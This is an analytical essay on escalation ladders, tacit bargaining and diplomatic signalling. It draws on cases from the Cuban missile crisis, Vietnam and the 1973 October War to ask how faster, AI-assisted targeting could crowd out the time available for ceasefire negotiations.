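Kahn also compared the groups to the floors of a department store. Leaders can choose among several options on one floor, but taking the elevator to the next is a bigger decision. According to Prospect, he called the ladder a "scenario generator" and warned that it simplified real crises. A government that has climbed one rung does not have to climb the next. A passage in the Hudson Institute's collection of his sayings shows that Kahn thought governments usually hold back from escalating more because they fear the other side will overreact than because of the losses the step itself would bring.

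Speed separates some of the upper rungs of Kahn's ladder. He put a "slow-motion" campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces, which he thought could last weeks or months, on rung 34, and a single salvo against some of those forces on rung 35. Destroying cities one at a time is on rung 39, and firing a salvo at them is on rung 40. The slower campaigns leave both governments a chance to bargain between attacks.

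Kahn made no such distinction for conventional war. Large conventional war is a single rung, number 12, whether a campaign makes 100 strikes a day or 1,000. When Georgetown Security Studies Review applied the ladder to the first eight months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war stayed near rung 12 for most of that time, reaching some of the other rungs out of order or not at all. The ladder therefore doesn't settle whether raising the tempo of a conventional campaign is itself escalation.

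### Limits that nobody negotiates

Thomas Schelling, an economist and former colleague of Kahn's at the research organisation RAND, asked how enemies come to respect limits they have never discussed, a process he called tacit bargaining. Each side looks for a limit that the other will also recognise, so the limits that last tend to be simple and to separate one kind of action from another. "No gas" is such a limit. A rule that allowed a little gas would leave open how much, where and against whom, and neither side could tell whether the other had kept it. In the Korean War, although no treaty required it, American aircraft mostly stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and the communist air forces did not attack American bases in Japan.

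By this reasoning, a limit on the number of strikes per day works poorly. An Iranian official who noticed the American pace fall in March 2026 could have taken it for an offer, a shortage of weapons or bad weather. A complete stop is much easier to recognise, and so is a rule about place, such as not striking the capital.

Schelling also thought that danger could be useful for putting pressure on a rival. He pictured two rivals roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. One can frighten the other by stepping down, even though neither knows exactly where they will start to slip. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A fast campaign raises the chance of slipping, because more can go wrong each day, so it might push an opponent to give way sooner. For that to work, the opponent needs enough time to give way before the next step down.

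### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side thinks has crossed a significant threshold. More violence is not always escalation by this definition. American submarines went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships to destroying Japan's wartime economy, but no single attack crossed such a threshold. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Prospect that adding air sorties is "not really escalation", but a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be.

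The authors separate escalation into three types by how it comes about, because each type needs a different remedy.

Deliberate escalation happens when a government crosses a threshold on purpose. It may want a direct military advantage, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, or it may want to signal that worse will follow. The other side can try to deter the step by making it look unlikely to work or too damaging to the government taking it. A force with a very high tempo might hope for "escalation dominance", the ability to raise the level of fighting in ways that the enemy can't match. RAND's historical cases suggest that this is hard to achieve against a committed enemy. The weaker side more often looks for its own advantage and prolongs the war. NATO came close to dominance over Serbia in 1999, when each of Belgrade's possible countermoves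 failed in turn.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the act crosses a threshold for the enemy, as when United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 and China intervened. A smaller example occurred during NATO's 1995 bombing of the Bosnian Serbs. Planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that war before and took the strike as a major escalation. Deterrence doesn't help here, because nobody has decided to escalate. The remedy is to learn the enemy's thresholds and explain one's own.

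RAND recommends that analysts look for the enemy's escalation thresholds before a campaign and throughout it. Faster targeting makes this harder. Software can quickly check whether a building is a radar station, but it takes more knowledge of the enemy to see that destroying this particular radar will look like preparation for an invasion. A staff that reviews 500 targets a day can easily miss such a case.

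Accidental escalation results from mistakes or from subordinates who act outside their orders. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Training and clear rules of engagement reduce accidents, but no force can eliminate them.

Suppose that one strike in a thousand goes wrong badly enough to cross a threshold. A campaign of 5,000 strikes will then produce about five such accidents at any speed, but in a faster campaign more of them are likely to fall in the few days when the two sides are trying to negotiate. Over three days, the chance of at least one serious accident is 26 percent at 100 strikes a day and 78 percent at 500.

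*Dangerous Thresholds* accepts the saying that weapons don't escalate and that "people escalate with weapons", but adds that a force with more speed, range and lethality can cross thresholds faster. It also found that American and Chinese military doctrine both emphasised surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to consider how an adversary would react to such operations in a limited war.

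### Why coming down is harder

Critics complain that the ladder is too neat. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that it can be "dangerously misleading" without Kahn's own explanations. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objected that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague research centre HCSS, points out that a single ladder can't represent how wars also spread to new places and new domains such as cyberspace.

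The most serious problem for signalling is that the two sides may see different rungs. Kahn knew this and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder quite different from his American one. Thresholds exist in people's minds, and an enemy can't discover one that nobody has yet thought about. RAND notes that leaders often don't know how they will react to an attack until it happens.

De-escalating is harder than escalating, though the image of a ladder suggests that the two are equally easy. RAND prefers the image of a treacherous mountainside with all-out war at the bottom, because "you cannot fall up a ladder" but you can slip down a slope. Escalation can happen by accident, while accidental de-escalation is "essentially unheard of". Some steps are also hard to reverse. Once both sides are used to attacks on power stations, for example, it is difficult to stop them while the war goes on. Losses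 make governments less willing to settle for a draw, and HCSS observes that not losing can become an aim in itself even if the original stakes were small.

To reduce the fighting, one side must hold back, and the other must notice and hold back in return. If the other side doesn't notice, the restraint brings no benefit and whoever argued for it loses influence at home. Restraint is harder to see than an attack because the evidence for it is that something didn't happen.

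A high tempo makes a halt in strikes easier to notice. If strikes arrive at random and at a steady rate, a gap in which three would normally have landed occurs by chance only about 5 percent of the time, so an observer can treat it as a real change. That gap lasts 43 minutes at 100 strikes a day and about nine minutes at 500. Restraint in one place takes longer to detect. If 2 percent of strikes normally hit the capital, an observer needs about 36 quiet hours there at 100 strikes a day, but only about seven at 500. Real strikes come in waves, so the actual delays are longer, but a halt is still easier to notice in a fast campaign than in a slow one.

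An observer can notice a pause without knowing what it means. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that leaders can come to believe everything the other side does is a trick, as Soviet leaders did in the early 1980s. Such a government would see a pause as time for the other side to reload.

### The signalling cycle

Suppose government A stops bombing government B's capital to show that it is ready to talk. A's order has to reach every unit, including aircraft already in the air. B's officers have to notice that the attacks have stopped and report it. B's analysts have to decide whether the reason is diplomacy, weather or a shortage of bombs. B's leaders then have to meet and argue about what to do, and they may need to consult an ally. Finally, B has to answer with restraint of its own or with a message, and A has to go through the same steps to understand the answer.

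If the two governments have no direct contact, a mediator also has to carry the messages. The exchange might reasonably take 72 hours, for example, with 12 for delivery, 12 for interpretation, 36 for debate and 12 for the answer to travel back. If A keeps striking everything except the capital while it waits, the number of strikes in that time depends on the tempo.

| Time until the answer arrives | At 100 strikes a day | At 300 a day | At 500 a day |
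|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| 12 hours | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 72 hours | 300 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 9 days (three exchanges of 72 hours) | 900 | 2,700 | 4,500 |

A force that strikes 500 targets a day would need its answer within about 14 hours to keep strikes per exchange of messages at 300. Encrypted links and machine translation could remove most of the delivery time, but the longest step, debate among B's leaders, would remain.

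Strikes that land during an exchange of messages can undermine it in several ways. Officials dealing with hundreds of new attacks have little attention left for an ambiguous hint from a foreign ambassador. A strike can contradict the offer by hitting something it seemed to protect. Strikes can also weaken the people in B's government who favour talks, since their opponents can point to the latest damage. B's forces will usually be firing back, so A's leaders have the same difficulties.

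Planning delays add to the confusion. American staffs plan most air strikes three days ahead, so Tuesday's strikes mostly follow guidance that commanders gave on Saturday. If A sends an offer on Monday, B will probably read Tuesday's strikes as a signal about the offer, although A's staff chose the targets before A made it. Faster planning would reduce this mismatch because A's strikes would reflect its new policy sooner.

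In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's head, argues that the usual openings for diplomacy disappear as the interval between an AI system's forecast and the military's action shrinks towards zero. He fears "flash wars", in which one side's software treats the other's defensive move as preparation for an attack and responds, and the other side's software does the same. His argument concerns systems that react to each other without waiting for people, and he gives no example of this happening. It applies less well to a campaign like the American one in Iran, where people approved strikes from long-prepared lists and could have stopped approving them.

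Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine why dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts never led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They don't think the danger was low, since American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. They attribute the outcome to direct channels between the two capitals, shared red lines, the loose control that patrons had over their local allies, and decision times of hours instead of seconds. They conclude that AI could make escalation too fast for diplomats to respond, but that it could also improve early warning and crisis management, and that the overall increase in risk may be small.

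### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a leader deliberately taking time before acting. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President John Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. His advisers considered an air attack, which the military planned to open with more than 1,000 flights on the first day. That is close to the number of targets American forces struck in Iran on 28 February 2026, so the military could have opened at a very high tempo in 1962 too. Kennedy spent six days in secret debate before choosing a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

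The quarantine took effect on 24 October. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, at 500 miles instead of 800, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think, and the president agreed. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that the Navy didn't move its ships as ordered. The president found other ways to slow things down. He let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October, and the first ship the Navy boarded, on the 26th, was a Lebanese-flagged freighter rather than a Soviet one.

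Information travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev had already ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back on 23 October, as Michael Dobbs showed in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), but Kennedy didn't learn of it for about a day. If the Navy had set out at once to intercept those ships, it would have been trying to stop vessels that were already leaving. On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a long letter to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and the full text took nearly 12 hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington.

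On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered, several incidents occurred that neither leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2 got lost and flew over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but there is no evidence that the submarine's captain received it. They also didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board, later said that the captain thought a war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before other officers calmed him down. Accounts differ on how close he came to using it.

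Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that American aircraft would bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2. When a site did shoot one down, Kennedy did not order the strike. That evening his brother told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would quietly remove its own missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and broadcast his answer by radio because ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow.

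Kennedy could spend an afternoon on the loss of one aircraft because there had been almost no other shooting. With hundreds of strikes a day on each side, no leader could give every incident that much thought. An officer in Cuba would also have found it much harder to tell an isolated reconnaissance flight from the start of an invasion.

Time pressure also helped end the Cuban missile crisis, so the case doesn't show that more time is always better. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that Washington needed an answer the next day, and Khrushchev settled quickly partly because he feared an American attack was close. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), some scholars believe nuclear-armed states can enter a crisis with little fear that it will turn nuclear, while others think escalation is highly plausible. If the first group is right, Kennedy's delays mattered less than they seem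 to have.

Both governments concluded that they needed a faster way to exchange messages. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the first "hotline". During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Moscow wouldn't think the United States was entering the war.

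A hotline shortens the time messages spend in transit, which leaves each side more time to think. It doesn't make either side trust the messages, and it works only if both governments are willing to use it. The United States and Iran have had no embassies in each other's capitals since 1980 and have relied on Switzerland, Oman and Qatar to carry messages, so each exchange also depends on how quickly a third party passes them on.

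### Marigold, December 1966

Johnson had less success with signals in Vietnam. From mid-1966, Janusz Lewandowski carried ideas between Hanoi and Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon. Lewandowski was the Polish member of the international commission that supervised the 1954 peace accords on Vietnam. The Italian ambassador hosted his meetings with Lodge. Washington code-named the contact Marigold.

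In late November Lewandowski visited Hanoi and met the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. On 1 December he gave Lodge ten points that he thought summed up the American position on a settlement. He said that if the points were accurate, an American should confirm them directly to the North Vietnamese ambassador in Warsaw. Washington agreed but added that some points were open to "important differences of interpretation". American officials expected the meeting around 6 December.

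On 2 December, a day after Lodge received the ten points, American aircraft bombed fuel and vehicle depots near Hanoi, and two days later they hit a rail yard near the city. Johnson's government had approved these targets in November, before Lewandowski came back with his offer, and bad weather had delayed the attacks. The North Vietnamese and the Poles couldn't know that, and they saw bombs fall near the capital just as the Americans said they were ready to talk.

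American aircraft bombed the same area again on 13 and 14 December. Old orders explained the earlier strikes, but this time Johnson let the bombing go ahead against the advice of several senior advisers. The Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, had also warned that more attacks would end the contact. The Poles then reported that Hanoi had broken it off. Shortly before Christmas Johnson banned strikes within ten nautical miles of the centre of Hanoi, but the North Vietnamese didn't resume the contact.

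The historian James Hershberg argued in *Marigold* (2012) that the failed Warsaw meeting was a real lost chance. He used Polish and Vietnamese sources to show that Hanoi had approved the meeting and sent an official to Warsaw with instructions for its ambassador. On 6 December the North Vietnamese waited for the American ambassador, John Gronouski, who never arrived because he was waiting for the Poles to arrange the meeting. Hershberg thinks direct talks could have started more than a year earlier than they did, when fewer than 7,000 of the 58,000 Americans who died in the war had been killed.

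Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suspected that the Poles had exaggerated what Hanoi would accept. Some later research on North Vietnam's leaders also gives reasons for doubt. Lien-Hang Nguyen's *Hanoi's War* (2012) describes a party leadership under Le Duan that was committed to military victory in the South and sidelined officials who favoured negotiation. Washington also insisted on a non-communist South Vietnam, which was incompatible with Hanoi's demand for a united country. Formal talks opened in Paris in May 1968 and took almost five years to produce an agreement.

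Hershberg's evidence that Hanoi was prepared to meet is strong, but the case that a meeting would have ended the war is much weaker. Ending the war required a deal that both sides preferred to more fighting, and nobody has shown that one existed in 1966. The missed appointment on 6 December also had nothing to do with bombing, so the contact might have failed even without the bombing.

Tempo alone doesn't explain the damage the strikes did. American aircraft flew about 79,000 attack sorties against North Vietnam in 1966, or more than 200 a day, yet Hanoi still agreed to meet. A few strikes near the capital mattered more than thousands elsewhere because of the meaning the Americans had given those places. RAND explains that the planners of the bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, chose targets gradually closer to Hanoi to show that continued resistance would bring worse damage. After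 nearly two years of this, the North Vietnamese had good reason to read a strike near Hanoi as a threat. A faster campaign would get through its target list sooner and would be more likely to hit a sensitive target in the few days when it mattered.

### Bombing pauses in Vietnam

Johnson also paused the bombing of the North for about five days in May 1965. The American embassy in Moscow tried to pass a message about the pause to the North Vietnamese embassy, which sent it back. If an answer takes 72 hours, five days leaves room for only one exchange. The next pause lasted 37 days, from Christmas Eve 1965 to the end of January 1966. That was enough time for a dozen exchanges, but Hanoi still rejected talks, so lack of time was not what kept the two sides apart that winter. North Vietnam used the pause to repair damage and move supplies.

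A limit on where American aircraft would bomb was the signal that finally led to talks. On 31 March 1968 Johnson announced that they would stop attacking most of North Vietnam, including the area around Hanoi, and three days later Hanoi agreed to talk. Total bombing hardly fell, because the Air Force and Navy moved their attacks to the southern part of North Vietnam and to Laos. This fits Schelling's view that a geographic limit is easier to recognise than a numerical one. Hanoi could also see that the American government was looking for a way out. The communists' Tet Offensive had failed militarily but had shocked the American public, and Johnson had said in his 31 March speech that he wouldn't run for re-election.

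### Tempo as a choice

People who doubt that speed makes wars harder to calm can point out that leaders decide how many strikes take place, and can order none. Kennedy never launched the 1,000 flights his military had planned. Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam several times, and the strikes of 13 and 14 December 1966 went ahead because he allowed them to. Even if software can prepare a strike in a minute, nobody has to carry it out immediately. A government could run its targeting system at full speed for three days without firing while it waited for an answer.

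Faster targeting can reduce the harm a failed ceasefire does to the attacker. Suppose an enemy repairs or moves 60 missile launchers during a three-day pause. A force that can find and strike 20 launchers a day needs three days to hit them all, while one that can manage 100 a day needs about 14 hours. This weakens the argument that a fast attacker will refuse to stop, at least while it has enough munitions and aircraft to resume at full speed. But the attacker's speed doesn't make the enemy any safer during the pause, so the enemy may still doubt that the pause is worth accepting.

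Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. In 1962, developing and studying the photographs and getting the results to Kennedy took two of the days before his announcement. Software that recognised the missile sites within minutes would have given his advisers most of those two days for debate, or let them start talking to Moscow earlier. A system that checks an alarm in seconds would leave more of the remaining minutes to decide what to do if it is real. Whether leaders get this extra time depends on what they ask for, since a commander whose staff finishes early can use the hours for diplomacy or to strike more targets.

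Software could also help prevent a repeat of December 1966. An official working on a peace offer could not read through every strike being prepared in a fast campaign, but a program could quickly find, within seconds, those planned within ten miles of the enemy capital. Someone who knew about the talks would still have to ask for the search. Marigold was so secret that very few people in Washington knew about it, and the officers who planned the strikes near Hanoi did not.

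## Faits accomplis and damage that cannot be undone

Johnson could order an end to the bombing of North Vietnam, but he could not undo the strikes that had already landed. Other acts of war are easier to reverse. An army can withdraw from a province it has occupied, and its government can ask for something in return.

### Taking instead of threatening

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling separated brute force, taking something whether or not the enemy agrees, from coercion, making the enemy hand it over by threatening something worse. A fait accompli lies between the two. A state takes something before the victim can respond and gambles that the victim will decide getting it back isn't worth a war. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014. A speaker in the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* put Ukraine's loss at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and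 most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty.

After a fait accompli, the victim rather than the attacker would have to start a war to get its way. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied bargaining in crises, on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger."

The earlier example, in which B can expect to get 25 of the 100 by fighting, shows why this can work. Suppose the two now hold 50 each. If A suddenly takes another 25, B is left with 25 and gains nothing by going to war. A then holds 75, the most B would have conceded, whereas in negotiations it might have had to settle for 65.

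In 2016, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar developed a formal theory of military faits accomplis. War on the Rocks reports that he traces the tactic to a commitment problem. That is plausible, because a state that already holds land doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise to hand it over.

Fearon modelled what happens when one state does this repeatedly and each gain improves its odds in a future war. If the first 25 raises A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, B can expect only 15 from fighting, and A can take another 10. As long as the odds shift gradually, B keeps giving way, because each loss is smaller than the cost of a war. B has reason to fight when losing one piece, such as a mountain pass, would shift the odds sharply. If A would then be almost certain to win any later war, B does better to fight while it can still expect 25.

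### How often seizure works

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, found that between 1918 and 2016 states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led the other side to give territory up.

Altman's figures count successes, so they don't give the odds that a particular attempt will work. They also leave out threats that governments made in private, which may succeed more often because the target can yield without public humiliation. But the figures suggest that states that wanted land have mostly taken it instead of bargaining for it. Theories of war that begin with an offer and a refusal don't describe most of these cases.

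Taking land can also go wrong. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis whose planners misjudged the response. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is a familiar example. The junta expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet.

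### What speed adds

A fast targeting system could produce many more changes of this kind, because it leaves less time for anyone to object. In 1973 the United Nations Security Council needed 16 days from the start of the October war to pass a ceasefire resolution. An attacker striking 300 targets a day would have hit 4,800 in that time. A mediator who arrived in the third week would find much of what the victim wanted to protect already gone.

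Success can also raise the attacker's demands. Destroying launchers and air defences improves its chances of winning, as capturing territory does in Fearon's model, so a government that would have settled for a limit on missiles in the first week may insist on their removal in the third. On Fearon's logic, a very fast campaign also gives the victim a reason to use its remaining weapons before the next wave destroys them, because the odds shift so abruptly.

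Some losses leave the victim wanting to avenge or recover them. Israel won the war of June 1967 in six days and took Sinai from Egypt, the Golan Heights from Syria, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan. Burr (2003) writes in *The October War and U.S. Policy* that the victory left Israel overconfident and made Egypt and Syria want their land back. The quick victory ended the fighting but did not settle the conflict, and Egypt and Syria attacked six years later.

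### Strikes destroy but do not seize

The term fait accompli doesn't fit most automated targeting well. In slides published by NSI (2018), a research company that works for the Pentagon, Altman listed the features of the tactic. The attacker wants to avoid a war rather than win one, has limited aims, takes its gains instead of receiving them as concessions, and doesn't disable or destroy the adversary. A campaign of several hundred strikes a day has few of these features, since it takes place during a war and is meant to destroy.

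Missiles and aircraft can't hold territory. If Russia had bombed Crimea in 2014 instead of occupying it, Ukraine would have kept a damaged peninsula. Ukraine could in principle fight to recover Crimea, but a counter-attack can't restore a destroyed reactor or bring back a general who has been killed. After losses like these, a government can accept the loss, try to rebuild, or retaliate. Because retaliation can't reverse the loss, there is no obvious point at which it has achieved enough.

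Fast targeting can still help an army take ground by destroying the artillery and command posts that would have stopped it. Unlike the destruction, the captured ground is something the army can trade in negotiations.

### What remains to bargain over

Suppose A holds something worth 20 to B but only 5 to A. A can return it for any concession worth between 5 and 20, and both sides will be better off. If A destroys it, that exchange is no longer possible. Schelling made a related point about threats, writing that an enemy is influenced by "violence that can still be withheld or inflicted", so a hostage is useful as leverage only while alive.

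| What the attacker has done | What it can offer in a deal | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied land | Withdrawal, at once or in stages | Observers see the troops leave |
| Surrounded an army | Food, water and a way out | Convoys arrive |
| Taken prisoners | Their return | Families and officials count them |
| Destroyed a factory or reactor | Money, help with rebuilding, an end to sanctions | Payments arrive, perhaps over years |
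| Killed people | Compensation and an apology | The money arrives, but nobody comes back |
| Left some targets standing | A promise not to strike them | It can't, except by waiting |

After a campaign of strikes alone, the attacker can mostly offer only a promise to stop striking. An enemy with a thousand intact sites has a good reason to settle for that, but a fast force can break the promise in a day. Withdrawing from captured territory is a more reliable concession because the attacker would have to fight its way back.

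A faster tempo uses up this leverage sooner. If B has 1,000 sites that it would make concessions to save, an attacker striking 50 a day still has 500 to bargain with after ten days, while one striking 500 a day has none left after two. A government that wants to keep leverage therefore has to decide in advance what to spare. If it does, speed can help it, because a few rapid strikes show how quickly it could destroy the rest.

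Money can sometimes make up for part of what an attacker has destroyed. In July 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and almost eight years later, in 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. No payment could make up in the same way for the killing of Iran's leaders in 2026, because they were among the people who would have had to negotiate.

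There is also a good case that seizing territory can make a war harder to end than bombing does. Captured territory helps bring peace only if the holder is willing to give it up, and holders often grow attached to it. Israel returned Sinai to Egypt under the 1979 peace treaty but kept the Golan Heights, which Burr describes as still contested, along with the West Bank. An occupation can prevent a settlement for decades, whereas after an air campaign nobody has to withdraw, so both sides can simply stop.

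Destroying a target has also sometimes ended a dispute, or seemed to. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Syria did not retaliate, which was easier because Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018. Iraq didn't strike back at the time when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined, covert effort to build a bomb. Each was a single raid, which a government can ignore far more easily than a campaign.

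### The trapped army, October 1973

In the October war of 1973, a fait accompli nearly widened the war and then helped to end it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to recover Sinai and thought a limited war would bring the United States into the diplomacy on terms he could use. His army crossed the Suez Canal and held a strip of the east bank. In mid-October an Israeli force under General Ariel Sharon crossed in the other direction and began to threaten the supply lines of Egypt's Third Army. *The Link Between War and Diplomacy* (Stein 2001) puts that army at 15,000 men, while *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, puts it at 20,000 men and 200 tanks.

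Sadat now wanted a ceasefire, and so did his Soviet suppliers. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, flew to Moscow on 20 October. He had hoped to use the need to consult Washington to stall while Israel advanced, so he was dismayed when President Richard Nixon gave him full authority to make a deal. Kissinger and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on a text anyway. The Security Council passed it as Resolution 338, and the ceasefire was due to begin at 6:52 p.m. on 22 October.

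Kissinger weakened the agreement before it took effect. A communications failure delayed his messages to Israel by several hours, and to make up for it he told the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that Washington would understand if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions". On the 22nd he stopped in Tel Aviv and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, "You won't get violent protests from Washington if something happens during the night". Meir said that Israel wouldn't stop if the Egyptians didn't. "Even if they do," Kissinger replied. That afternoon Israel's chief of staff, General David Elazar, told him that the army could finish off the Third Army in two or perhaps three days, and Kissinger didn't warn him against it.

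Kissinger expected the deadline to slip by a few hours, and Israeli commanders took this as permission to finish the encirclement. Burr says it remains unclear who fired first after the deadline, but Israel moved huge quantities of equipment across the canal that night and surrounded the Third Army. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he might have encouraged the Israelis.

Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv. On 23 October he used the hotline, for the first time since the 1967 war, to demand that Nixon stop the Israelis. The Security Council told both armies to return to the positions they had held when the ceasefire began, but nobody had an agreed map of those positions. Washington publicly supported the return, but Kissinger privately told Dinitz that he had instructed the American envoy at the United Nations to "delay and confuse" it.

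Sadat then asked for American and Soviet troops to police the ceasefire. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed in a letter to Nixon that their two countries send the troops together. If the Americans refused, he wrote, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

The Americans knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift to Egypt had stopped, perhaps to free the aircraft to carry troops. Nixon, in the middle of the Watergate scandal, was asleep, and his chief of staff declined to wake him. Kissinger, the defence secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials met in the White House. At 11:41 that night they raised American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3, for the first time since the Cuban missile crisis. They also alerted the 82nd Airborne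 Division, moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean and sent Brezhnev a stern reply in Nixon's name that Nixon had not seen.

Brezhnev was bluffing. He had added the sentence about unilateral steps himself, to push the Americans into restraining Israel, and the Soviet leadership had no serious plan to intervene. Poor communications made things worse, because Moscow believed the fighting was still heavy when the Americans had reports that the front was quiet. Brezhnev rejected advice to mobilise and waited for Nixon to calm down. On 25 October the Security Council called for an immediate ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it.

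The Egyptian Third Army, whose encirclement had caused the crisis, was still trapped. On 26 October it tried to break out and failed, and Sadat threatened to open its supply lines by force. Schlesinger wanted to fly in supplies on American aircraft. Kissinger refused, but he pressed Israel hard to let food and water through. He did not want Israel defeated, but by then he also wanted the Egyptian army to survive, because its destruction could have brought the Soviet Union in and would have left Sadat unable to negotiate. Egypt agreed to direct military talks in return for one convoy of non-military supplies. On 28 October Israeli and Egyptian generals met at kilometre 101 on the road from Cairo to Suez.

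### How Israel and Egypt traded it

Israel's negotiator, Major General Aharon Yariv, thought that Sadat could not accept the loss of the Third Army (Stein, 1992, *Interview with Major General Aharon Yariv*). Losing it would have wiped out the political value of Sadat's early successes and perhaps ended his presidency. Some Israeli officers wanted to destroy the army in revenge for the surprise attack. But it was more useful to Israel if it survived, because Israel wanted its prisoners back and Egypt would return them in exchange for supplies.

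Israel and Egypt signed their first deal, a six-point agreement, within two weeks, on 11 November. Three days later they agreed on how to carry it out. The Jewish Press (2018) lists among its terms an exchange of prisoners, United Nations convoys for the Third Army, and United Nations checkpoints in place of Israeli ones on the road. Egypt returned 233 Israelis and Israel returned 8,300 Egyptians, according to iKonnect's *The Israel Egypt Agreement on Disengagement*.

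The argument over land was harder. Time reported that Egypt wanted Israel to go back to the lines of 22 October, before the encirclement. Israel replied that nobody had charted those lines and proposed the 6 October lines instead, under which Egypt would have lost its foothold on the east bank. They eventually dropped both ideas. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had suggested separating the armies, with Israel east of the canal, Egypt west of it and a demilitarised zone between them. Under the agreement of 18 January 1974, Israel pulled back from the canal, but Egypt kept limited forces on the east bank, and a United Nations buffer zone separated the two armies.

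Israel had its own reasons to leave. Its lines west of the canal were dangerously overextended, and according to the Israel State Archives' *The Separation of Forces Agreement with Egypt, January 1974*, the government wanted to send its reservists home and avoid a war of attrition. The Third Army had been cut off for about three months by the time Israeli troops reopened the road.

The siege was not the only reason for the deal. Sadat had gone to war in order to negotiate, so he might have accepted similar terms without it. Egypt also held prisoners and part of the east bank of the Suez Canal, so both governments had something to trade. If Brezhnev's threat had been real, the encirclement might have led to a much larger war before anyone could use it as leverage.

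A faster force could have destroyed the Egyptian Third Army before diplomats could use its survival as leverage. At 300 targets a day, striking 200 tanks would take 16 hours, assuming the force could find them all. Kissinger needed about four days to move from tolerating the Israeli advance to insisting on food for the Egyptians. But Israeli aircraft and artillery could have severely damaged the Third Army in those four days, and American pressure and Israel's own interests held Israel back. A government with faster weapons could also choose restraint, but it would have to decide sooner.

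### The promise of a quick victory

Fast targeting might also make wars longer by encouraging governments to start them with unrealistic hopes. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often go to war with a theory of rapid, fairly easy victory, often involving a new technology. Germany relied on railways and the Schlieffen Plan in 1914. The United States counted on helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, and on precision weapons in Iraq in 2003, where the fighting continued long after the quick invasion. Vladimir Putin may have expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as smoothly as the seizure of Crimea. O'Hanlon worries that AI could give leaders similar confidence, especially if it seems to offer a quick way to remove an enemy's leadership. When such hopes fail, he writes, the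 wars usually drag on.

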